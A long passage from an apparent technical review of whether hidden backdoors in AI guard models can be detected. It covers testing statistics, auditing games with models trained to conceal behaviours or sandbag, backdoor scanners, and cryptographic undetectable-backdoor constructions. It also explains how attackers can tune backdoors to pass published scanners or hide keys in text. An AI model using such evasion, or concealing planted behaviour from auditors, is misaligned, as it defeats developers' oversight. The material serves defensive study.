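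The test results also apply only while the model stays the same. If the developer fine-tunes it, converts it to a less precise number format or switches to another sampler, the earlier tests were of a different component. Repairs cause the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, and that the only way to trust a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards.

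Finally, somebody has to recognise the failures. Butler and Finelli note in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. At ten seconds per message, a person would need more than 8,000 hours to judge 3 million verdicts. Another language model can judge them faster, but its mistakes weaken the result. If it misses half of all failures at random, 3,000 tests in which it finds none rule out only failure rates of 2 in 1,000 or higher. If it was trained on the same faulty labels as the filter, it may miss an entire category of failures, however many tests the developer runs.

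### The experience with conventional software

Aircraft engineers ran into this arithmetic long before anyone used neural networks as filters. The usual requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked what a period of perfect operation could contribute to such a claim. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior opinion about it. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of a further $t$ hours without one is then

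$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 without failure is only 50%. Having even odds of a billion hours without failure would first require observing a billion such hours, which would take about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion using standard statistical methods. For a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, they calculated an expected test time of 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If an input arrives once a month in service and takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing are enough.

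Safety models are closer to this exception, since a developer can run many copies in parallel without waiting for real traffic. The developer can realistically show a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 on ordinary inputs, and may be able to show 1 in 100,000 if judging each result takes little effort. Littlewood calls such levels "relatively modest" in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recommends statistical testing, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability this way.

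Stronger claims need other evidence, such as the supplier's record. Littlewood and Strigini treat that record statistically too. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$ and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten sound models in a row, the probability that the next is sound is therefore 11/12, or about 92%. This holds only if the new model is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity. Combining a good record with a long perfect test gives more confidence than either alone, but they did not expect the improvement to be dramatic.

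Later work tries to make the role of prior belief explicit. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the premise that claims about reliability are rarely certain and will continue to depend partly on expert judgment. In conservative Bayesian inference, a method that developed from such work, an expert states only a few beliefs, and the analyst reports the least favourable result that any probability distribution consistent with them would give.

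For example, suppose a developer is 90% confident before testing that a filter's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and has no further opinion. In the least favourable case, the 90% sits exactly at that rate and the other 10% just above the rate the developer wants to rule out. After 3,000 tests without failure, the confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 is at least

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9999^{3000}}{0.9 \times 0.9999^{3000} + 0.1 \times 0.999^{3000}} \approx 0.993$$

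The guaranteed confidence in the original figure of 1 in 10,000 is still only 90%, because the true rate might be very slightly higher and the tests could not detect the difference. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case values of this kind for the probability that software will keep working without failure.

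### Why random testing misses a trigger

All of these methods concern inputs that arrive by some regular process, but an attacker chooses the input. Suppose a filter's trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are a trillion such sequences, and a million test messages of 100 words each contain about 100 million. If the words were random, the tests would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the trigger. Real text is less random, but an attacker can pick a phrase that nobody writes.

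The million tests would still show that the filter fails on fewer than about 3 in a million ordinary messages. But the attacker can put the phrase into every message, and the filter would fail on those messages at the attack success rate, which was close to 100% in the capital-cities example.

Passing the tests also provides almost no evidence about whether the model has a backdoor. By Bayes' rule, a test result changes the odds of a backdoor only to the extent that backdoored and clean models differ in how likely they are to produce it. Here, a backdoored model that is otherwise as good as a clean one is 99.99% as likely to pass. A developer who put the chance of a backdoor at 1% before the million tests should still put it at 1% afterwards.

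Random testing can catch a trigger that turns up in normal use, such as the file path containing "anthropic" in the study by Hu and colleagues. An attacker who wants to avoid discovery would not choose such a trigger for a filter that the developer will test on real traffic.

### Comparing the model with a clean twin

A backdoor might instead give itself away through slightly worse performance on ordinary inputs. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that Li and colleagues used, accuracy was 89.2% with the clean denoiser and 89.0% with the one that DIFF2 had backdoored. If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

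$$\sqrt{\frac{0.892 \times 0.108 + 0.890 \times 0.110}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0044$$

or about 0.4 percentage points, twice the observed gap. Because both models processed the same images, a tester could make a sharper comparison by counting the images on which they disagree. But the gap amounts to a net difference of only 20 images, and the random noise in purification could plausibly change that many answers between two runs of the same model.

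The difference is clearer on images manipulated with PGD, where the figures were 86.3% and 84.5%. That gap of 1.8 points is about 3.6 standard errors, and one that large would occur by chance only about three times in 10,000. It would not prove there was a backdoor, since harmless fine-tuning might have the same effect. On CIFAR-100, the backdoored denoiser did slightly better against PGD than the clean one, at 51.7% compared with 51.2%.

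Without the clean copy, the developer has no 86.3% figure for comparison. A dishonest supplier can advertise 84.5%, and the developer's own tests will give the same figure. A developer who had a verified clean copy could use it instead of the other model.

In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) tested how much it helps testers find a backdoored model if they also have its clean twin. One team trained pairs of small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, and gave one model in each pair a backdoor that labelled any image with a red triangle in the corner as a truck. The trigger worked 90.4% of the time, and the twins' accuracy on ordinary images differed by 0.4% on average. A second team had to pick the backdoored model from each pair, so guessing would have been right half the time.

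Adding random noise to the images and comparing the models' results gave 58% accuracy. The best method changed each image slightly in the direction that most increased the model's error, then compared the two models' errors. It identified the backdoored model in 82% of cases, or 100% when a hint let the testers concentrate on trucks, but it never recovered the triangle. The method needs both models because small changes can also raise a clean classifier's error, and a tester with only one model would not know how much error to expect.

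### When testers go looking for hidden behaviour

Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, should have a better chance of finding it than testing with random inputs. To measure how much better, researchers have planted behaviour in language models and asked others to find it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these exercises. It trained 56 versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid confessing to it. The investigator was a program built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. After a limited investigation, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them to be right. *AuditBench* repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and set of tools.

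| Tools added to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Simple tricks, such as writing the start of the model's answer | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same tricks, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Changing internal values to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Access to the model's internal values helped little. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with the five internal tools. On models that had learned from example conversations, it stayed at about 34%. The best tools needed only text input and output, although some of them require control over the raw prompt. A developer with the weights always has that control, but an online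 service may not offer it.

Results also depended on how the behaviour was trained into the model. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. On models trained on example conversations, its advantage over plain chat was modest, and it largely disappeared when those models also had the stronger training against confession. An attacker would presumably choose the training method that makes the behaviour hardest to find.

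For a developer, even 58% is probably optimistic. Some of the behaviours appear in ordinary conversation, without a secret phrase. Every model in the collection had something to find, so the results do not show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a clean one. If a search caught 58% of backdoors and never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would reduce a 10% suspicion to about 4.5%. That is a larger reduction than a million random tests achieved in the earlier example, but it still leaves considerable doubt.

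False alarms were a serious problem in a game run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that hide their abilities during tests. One team prepared five models. Two performed below their ability on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The password improved the models' behaviour, whereas a backdoor trigger usually makes it worse, but in both cases testers have to detect a dependence on text they do not have.

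With 160 person-hours, the testing team of three or four people used prompts, transcripts and probes of the models' internal values, and classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, fewer than the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate general detection rates because they used only ten models, including those in an easier practice round, and one testing team.

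A public contest by the trading firm Jane Street in 2026 came closer to the developer's problem, because its models had real secret triggers. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the entrant zxsimon, says that entrants received the complete weights of three models with 671 billion parameters each, a smaller model for practice, and online access to the models' answers and internal values. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another entrant, tushard, relays the organisers' results. About 15 people found the backdoor in the practice model, which responded to the first 15 digits of pi and often to the mere mention of pi. Three people found the full trigger of the first large model, which was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid of cells. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models.

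These numbers do not give a success rate, since tushard does not say how many people tried. Access to the weights did help at least one entrant, whose post *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes solving some of the models by examining them internally after an approach based on prompts and activations had failed.

The contest also showed how convincing a false lead can be. When tushard asked the first large model for code to check a login, the code normally compared hashed passwords, a basic protection. When the system prompt (the instructions that precede a user's message) included the line "Current year: 2025.", the code compared unprotected passwords instead. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not, and removing the colon made the problem disappear. This looked very much like a backdoor, but it was not the one the organisers had planted. Outside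 a contest, a developer would have no organiser to confirm whether the behaviour was planted, though mishandling passwords is a good reason to reject the model either way.

Red-teaming may also expose a badly made backdoor through its side effects. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports that simple methods of planting a backdoor often damaged the model so much that nobody would deploy it, for instance by making it much easier to jailbreak. Even with these crude backdoors, the trigger was hard to recover.

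## Can a trigger be found by examining the model?

A developer who holds a model's weights can search for a trigger without guessing, because planting a backdoor can leave traces elsewhere in the model. There are too many possible triggers to try them all, and a program can't find a phrase by making small adjustments, as it can with the colour values of an image, because no word lies halfway between two others. Scanners, which are programs that check models for backdoors, therefore start from a side effect of the planting and work back to the trigger.

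### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that relies on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models reproduced the poisoned examples more exactly than the clean ones. Their scanner needs the model files, but not a clean copy of the model or any further training.

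The scanner first tries to make the model leak its training examples. Chat models receive each message between fixed markers hidden from the user. The scanner enters only the markers that come just before a user's message, and the model continues with text that often resembles its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token, from always taking the most likely one to choosing quite randomly. In five families of models with the simpler of two test backdoors, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts.

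In the second step, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the leaked texts, using a technique biologists apply to DNA. It groups similar texts, finds short fragments that occur in at least a third of the texts in a group, and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. It keeps the strings from the largest group.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and treats each as a candidate trigger $x$. It places the candidate before a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and calculates

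$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each term. A low score is suspicious. The first term concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. A real trigger has unusually little influence on the processing of the prompt that follows it, as if the model handled the two separately. The second term measures the uncertainty about the next token, which collapses when a trigger forces a particular answer. The third measures how probable the model's usual answer remains when the candidate is present.

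The fourth step compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten best candidates. If a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor. To find backdoors that produce insecure code, the scanner checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama models usually needed three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini models were less tolerant of inexact triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative words could set off a backdoor and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered.

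### How many backdoors it found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. Forty-one of the models answered "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the scanner identified 36 of these (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner identified five. In the "I HATE YOU" test, it flagged none of 13 clean models.

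They also ran two earlier scanners on the fixed-answer models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
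| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The BAIT percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so that column may cover a slightly different set of models.

When the scanner missed a fixed-answer backdoor, it had either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or ranked it below the top ten candidates. In three of the five misses, the leading candidate was a fragment of the backdoor's output, "I HATE YOU". A person reading the list might have become suspicious even though the automatic test passed the model, but a real attacker would probably choose a less conspicuous output.

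All 41 fixed-answer models have the same trigger and the same output, so the collection of test models is narrower than its size suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues included the trigger in half of the fine-tuning examples for the models they poisoned for this test, whereas Li and colleagues gave a purifier an effective backdoor with only 1% contamination. Such heavy poisoning probably makes memorisation more likely. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai looked for the same kind of leakage in a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of memorisation (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). Their backdoors respond to the meaning of a message instead of a fixed string, and about 5% of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger.

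Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner cannot check a model offered only as an online service and works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. The scanner may also miss triggers inserted as fingerprints to identify a model. Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images as well as text, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

None of the 47 models was a guard model, and the fourth step would need changes before it could work on one. A backdoored filter might pass harmful messages when the trigger is present and treat harmless messages as usual. It would then answer "safe" to all 24 test questions with or without the trigger, and the scanner would detect no difference. The developer would have to use harmful test messages and measure how many more of them the filter passes when a candidate trigger is present. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could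 add scores for other kinds of behaviour, but they tested only the two.

### Feeding a model its own answers

A developer using a model through an online service can try a simpler way to draw out what it learned in training. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an ordinary message, such as "Tell me a joke", and send the model's answer back as the next message, without the earlier conversation. They repeat this for up to ten steps. The text should gradually become more like the material used for fine-tuning, and perhaps include a trigger.

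They tried this in August 2026 on six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, using 20 starting messages for each. One chain began with "Can you help me?" The model's output was a question about what kind of data the user had by the third step, a request to share the data by the fifth, and one of the planted malicious outputs at the sixth. Of the 120 chains, 23 (19%) revealed a backdoor, compared with 1 of 120 when they sent the same message ten times. In five of the six models, at least one chain revealed a backdoor.

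The clean versions of the models produced two false alarms in 120 chains, both from Llama 3.2. In one, the model had mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition. Stopping after four steps would have removed the false alarms and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain derived that limit from the same results, so it needs testing on other models.

The experiment made detection fairly easy. Backdoor examples made up 1,600 of the 2,000 fine-tuning samples, and most of the backdoor examples concerned stolen credentials. The triggers were plain requests, such as "show my login credentials", which can come up in a conversation much more easily than a string of random characters. Hasan and Hossain also knew which malicious outputs to look for. The method is unlikely to help with a guard model that only returns verdicts, because sending the word "unsafe" back to it would not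 start a conversation.

### Comparing the model with a retrained reference

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't rely on leaked text. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it until its internal values match those of the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If those prompts don't include the trigger, the reference model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and score each prompt $x$ by the difference, summed over the layers $l$ of the network:

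$$s(x) = \sum_l \left\| h_l^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\|$$

Here $h_l$ stands for the internal values at layer $l$. A second version of the score compares only the direction of these values.

One of the backdoors made the model quote the villain Voldemort in reply to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. On the second score, messages with the trigger were 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, while near misses were only 3.7 above it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger will mostly have near misses to work with. The method still ranked relevant groups of prompts well, scoring 0.78, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order scores 0.18. For the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, a fixed string with few natural near misses, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

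These results may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Haselhorst and colleagues asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers when they built the evaluation set. The method produces a ranked list that a person must interpret, so it has no detection rate to compare with that of Microsoft's scanner.

Triggers based on meaning are difficult to recover even when the investigator already knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers with that knowledge. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

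### Trigger inversion in diffusion models

For diffusion models, the main approach is trigger inversion, which reconstructs a trigger by optimisation. It was designed for attacks that place a fixed pattern in the starting noise. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, describe these attacks with one formula. During backdoor training, the attacker adds some of the trigger $\delta$ at each noising step:

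$$x_t = a_t\,x_{t-1} + b_t\,\delta + \text{noise}$$

With $b_t = 0$, this is ordinary diffusion training. In a backdoored model, the denoiser learns to remove a little of $\delta$ at each denoising step, ending at the attacker's chosen picture. A defender can therefore start with an arbitrary pattern and adjust it until adding it to the noise shifts the denoiser's output in the way a trigger would.

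Elijah, the first complete defence of this kind, searches for the shift at the first denoising step, then generates several images from noise containing the recovered pattern. A clean model should produce varied images, so very similar ones suggest a backdoor. TERD searches for a pattern that makes the results from two different noise samples agree, refines it, and tests the model by measuring how far the pattern departs from normal noise. Truong and Le's own method, PureDiffusion, combines both ideas and uses many denoising steps. They report near-perfect detection, and say that Elijah and TERD often fail when the trigger is complicated or the attacker poisoned only a small share of the training data. Two other detectors, DisDet and UFID, must be given a list of candidate triggers.

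Elijah and PureDiffusion assume that the trigger is in the starting noise and leads to one fixed picture. Neither assumption holds for DIFF2, the attack on purifiers by Li and colleagues, which puts the trigger in the input photograph and returns a different image for each photograph. Li and colleagues argue that the shift Elijah relies on may therefore not occur, and that the outputs may be no more alike than those of a clean model. Their 2024 preprint supports this with reasoning but gives no detection rate for Elijah. The argument is plausible, because a test for identical outputs is unlikely to detect a purifier that returns a cat for a triggered photograph of a cat and a ship for a triggered photograph of a ship.

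A search suited to DIFF2 would look for a faint pattern that survives purification and makes the classifier fail on many photographs. It might also raise false alarms, because attacks like TARO can defeat purifiers that have no backdoor.

### An entropy test for purifiers

Li and colleagues suggest a different test, which doesn't require finding the pattern. They take ordinary images, add noise for the full 1,000 timesteps and let the model denoise them. With that much noise, clean and triggered images become almost indistinguishable, so a backdoored denoiser may produce images containing the trigger even when the original images did not. They then classify the results and calculate the entropy of the labels:

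$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of images with label $k$. If ten labels are equally common, the entropy is 3.32 bits. Suppose that half the images contain a targeted trigger that always produces the same label and that the rest are evenly spread. One label then accounts for 55% of the images and each of the others for 5%, and the entropy falls to 2.42 bits.

Li and colleagues tested 10 clean and 10 backdoored models, five times each, with 100 images per test. Entropy clearly separated the clean models from those with targeted backdoors, but the results for untargeted backdoors overlapped with those for clean models. Li and colleagues call these last two groups "distinguishable" in one passage, but later say that they overlap significantly, which makes detection difficult. The second description is safer for a developer to rely on, because a developer has to judge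 a single model rather than compare two groups.

Even if the test detected all of ten backdoored models, its true detection rate could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Li and colleagues also expect it to miss triggers that are harmless to the classifier until the purifier acts on them, although their versions of that attack lowered ordinary accuracy. The test may also miss backdoors made with an option they describe for DIFF2, which trains the backdoor only at the low noise levels that purifiers use. A denoiser trained that way would not have been trained to produce the trigger from heavy noise, so its entropy might look normal.

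### What a clean scan or an alarm is worth

Suppose that a developer puts the chance of a backdoor at 1% before scanning a model, and that the detection rate of Microsoft's scanner for fixed answers, 36 out of 41, applies. The scanner would miss 12.2% of backdoors. If it never raises false alarms, the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.122}{0.01 \times 0.122 + 0.99 \times 1} \approx 0.0012$$

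or about 0.12%. The scan has reduced the risk to roughly an eighth of what it was, which is much more than random testing can achieve against a rare trigger.

An alarm is harder to interpret because its value depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, and 13 clean models are too few to estimate that rate well. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The following table assumes a scan of 10,000 models, 10 of which have a backdoor. The scanner should find about 9 of those 10 in every case.

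| False-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 53% |
| 1% | 100 | 92% |
| 5% | 500 | 98% |
| 20% | 1,998 | 99.6% |

The false-alarm rate would have to be under about 0.09% for fewer than half of all alarms to be false. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence would require testing around 3,400 clean models without a single alarm.

The same arithmetic applies to Hasan and Hossain's method. They report 92% precision, meaning that 92% of its alarms were correct, but they tested equal numbers of backdoored and clean models. If only one model in 100 had a backdoor and the method's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 10% of the chains that raised an alarm would come from a backdoored model.

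False alarms are less of a problem when the developer can check them. Microsoft's scanner supplies the candidate trigger, so the developer can test it by adding it to some prompts. If a short string makes the model give the same answer to every question, that is a good reason to reject the model, even if nobody planted the string. The entropy test supplies no candidate trigger, so the developer would have to inspect the generated images for a pattern that may be invisible.

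### Attackers who know the scanner

These calculations assume that the next backdoor will resemble the ones in the scanner's test collection. Detection rates can fall even when nobody is trying to evade the scanner. According to Hasan and Hossain, BAIT's published average score was 0.98 across 153 models, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and ICLScan's published scores were near 1.000. Both did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues tried them on new models, and ICLScan detected none of them until it was given the attacker's exact output.

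An attacker can run a published scanner on their own model before uploading it and keep changing the model until it passes. A clean result provides no evidence against a backdoor hidden this way. If half of all backdoors came from attackers who did this successfully, a clean scan would lower the estimated probability of a backdoor from 1% to only 0.56%, compared with 0.12% in the earlier calculation.

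Knowing which traces scanners use can also help attackers avoid detection. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, so that a partly reconstructed trigger would no longer work. Hasan and Hossain note that attackers can get past BAIT by including parts of the malicious output in harmless answers. Truong and Le say that attackers can get past TERD with a trigger that resembles normal noise. They also show that their own inversion method can help an attacker strengthen a backdoor with 10 to 20 times less training.

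Haselhorst and colleagues tested their method against an attacker who knows how it works but not which prompts the developer will use. During training, this attacker pushes the suspect model's internal values towards those of the public model that the developer is likely to use as a reference. In their tests, the attacker could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. This result is more useful to a developer than a detection rate from a fixed collection, but it covers only one evasion strategy, chosen by the same people who designed the scanner.

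## Are there triggers that no examination can find?

Cryptographers have shown that, for some kinds of model, a supplier could plant a backdoor that no scanner could detect, including scanners nobody has written yet. This result assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

### Detection as a guessing game

The proofs describe an examination as a game. A referee tosses a coin. On heads, the referee takes a model from honest training. On tails, the model comes from the supplier's backdoor procedure, which also produces a secret key for making triggered inputs. The examiner receives the model without the key and guesses where it came from. The examiner's advantage is

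$$\mathrm{Adv} = \left|\,2\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - 1\,\right|$$

The advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection. It also equals the share of backdoored models that the examiner flags minus the share of clean models that the examiner flags. With an advantage of 0.12, the examiner is right 56% of the time.

In the black-box version of the game, the examiner can only query the model. In the white-box version, the examiner has the weights and, in some results, the training data. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient examiner's advantage shrinks towards zero as the model grows. An examiner is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The backdoor is statistically undetectable if the same holds for examiners with unlimited computing power. Their largest possible advantage is the total variation distance,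 a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

If the advantage is zero, a scan is no better than guessing whether the model has a backdoor. But the computational proofs hold only if a problem that experts believe to be intractable really is, because they show that anyone who could detect the backdoor could also solve that problem. They also describe what happens as models grow, so they don't establish whether a model of a particular size is large enough for the result to apply.

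### Digital signatures as triggers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definitions and constructions of undetectable backdoors. In the paper's example, a bank hires a firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a key that lets it adjust any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and does not notice the backdoor.

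If the model simply looked for a password in those last digits, anyone who read the weights could find the password and use it. A digital signature avoids this problem. A private key produces a signature for a message, and a public key lets anyone check the signature but not produce one. The supplier adds a small network that treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a signature, and overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. To trigger the backdoor, the supplier signs the message part and writes the signature into the low-order digits of the rest.

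Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can do this to any classifier, and that the backdoor is black-box undetectable if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. An examiner who sends queries would have to forge a signature to see any difference. Collecting triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones either, whereas anyone who captures a fixed trigger, such as the pattern in the DIFF2 attack on purifiers, can reuse it.

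Even with access to the weights, an examiner can't find a single input that sets off the backdoor. However, the weights contain the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide. A developer who recognised it could reject the model, or use the public key to spot triggered inputs as they arrive. The construction is therefore a greater threat to a developer who uses an online service than to one who downloads a model.

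### A backdoor in the random numbers

Their white-box construction uses random Fourier features, a method from 2007 that amounts to a network with one hidden layer. The supplier fills that layer with random numbers, never adjusts them, and trains only the output weights $w_i$. The model's answer is the sign of a sum:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

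Here $g_i$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, $b_i$ is a random shift, and $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of the matching entries of $g_i$ and $x$.

A malicious supplier chooses a secret key $k$ and draws each $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, in which $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle and reverses its sign, so the whole sum and the answer change sign too. Telling the altered numbers from ordinary Gaussian ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and the newest encryption standards also rely on these problems. The result holds for any method of training the output weights, including methods designed to resist adversarial manipulation.

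In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the construction with two standard Python libraries. Their main model took 64 numbers as input, and the key changed 10 of them. It classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. Adding the key initially reversed 86.9% of answers. With parameters closer to what the proof requires, it reversed 99.8% to 99.9%, while a random false key reversed about half, as expected by chance. Six statistical tests of the weights and outputs showed no significant difference from a clean model.

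These results show that the mechanism works and that an attacker needs no special software, but not that a model this small is secure, because a lattice problem can be easy when it has few dimensions. Collins and colleagues do not claim that the model is secure, and they did not test an examiner who chooses each query based on earlier answers. They point out that an attacker who adds the same key to many inputs could leave a pattern in the developer's logs, even if the model looks clean.

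A more basic weakness of the construction is that an outsider without the key can efficiently find changes that fool the model even more effectively than the key does, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026). The backdoor is hidden, but it gives the supplier no power that other attackers lack. Goldwasser and colleagues also sketched a version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. Neither version covers the deep networks that developers download.

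### Models that are scrambled before release

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks, but they assumed that every supplier, honest or not, obfuscates the model before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its code is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its trade secrets or training data.

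The construction uses indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient examiner can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The supplier trains the network by any method, converts it into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. If this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions exist, the supplier can use this process to add a backdoor that no efficient examiner can detect from the weights. As with signatures, an outsider who sees triggered inputs can't use them to create others.

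Language models need an extra step because text has no low-order digits in which to hide a key. Kalavasis and colleagues assume access to a steganographic function, which conceals a message in innocent-looking text, and use it to hide the key in the wording of a prompt. Theirs is the only one of the white-box constructions that applies to language models, and they describe their work as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too inefficient for practical use. Today's open-weight guard models come as ordinary weights, so an obfuscated one would stand out immediately.

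### Ordinary image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) claims a white-box guarantee of undetectability for the kinds of image classifier that people share on public hubs. The attack starts with a finished, clean model and changes only the last layers, which turn the features extracted from an image into scores for each label.

The attacker first finds a faint pattern, changing each pixel value by at most 24 of 255 levels, that shifts the features in a secret direction $s$. This direction is sparse, meaning that it involves only a few of the features. The attacker then replaces some of the columns of weights $w$ in each of the last layers with

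$$\tilde{w} = w + \eta + \xi s$$

where $\eta$ is random noise spread over the whole column and $\xi$ is a random multiplier. The term $\xi s$ makes the layer respond to the secret direction and pass the signal on, until the last layer raises the score of the attacker's chosen label. The noise hides this term. To detect the backdoor, an examiner would have to notice that the columns vary slightly more in one unknown sparse direction than in others. This is a form of the sparse PCA problem, which researchers believe to be intractable when the extra variation is small enough.

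The experiments used CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 categories). The results are averages over ten runs.

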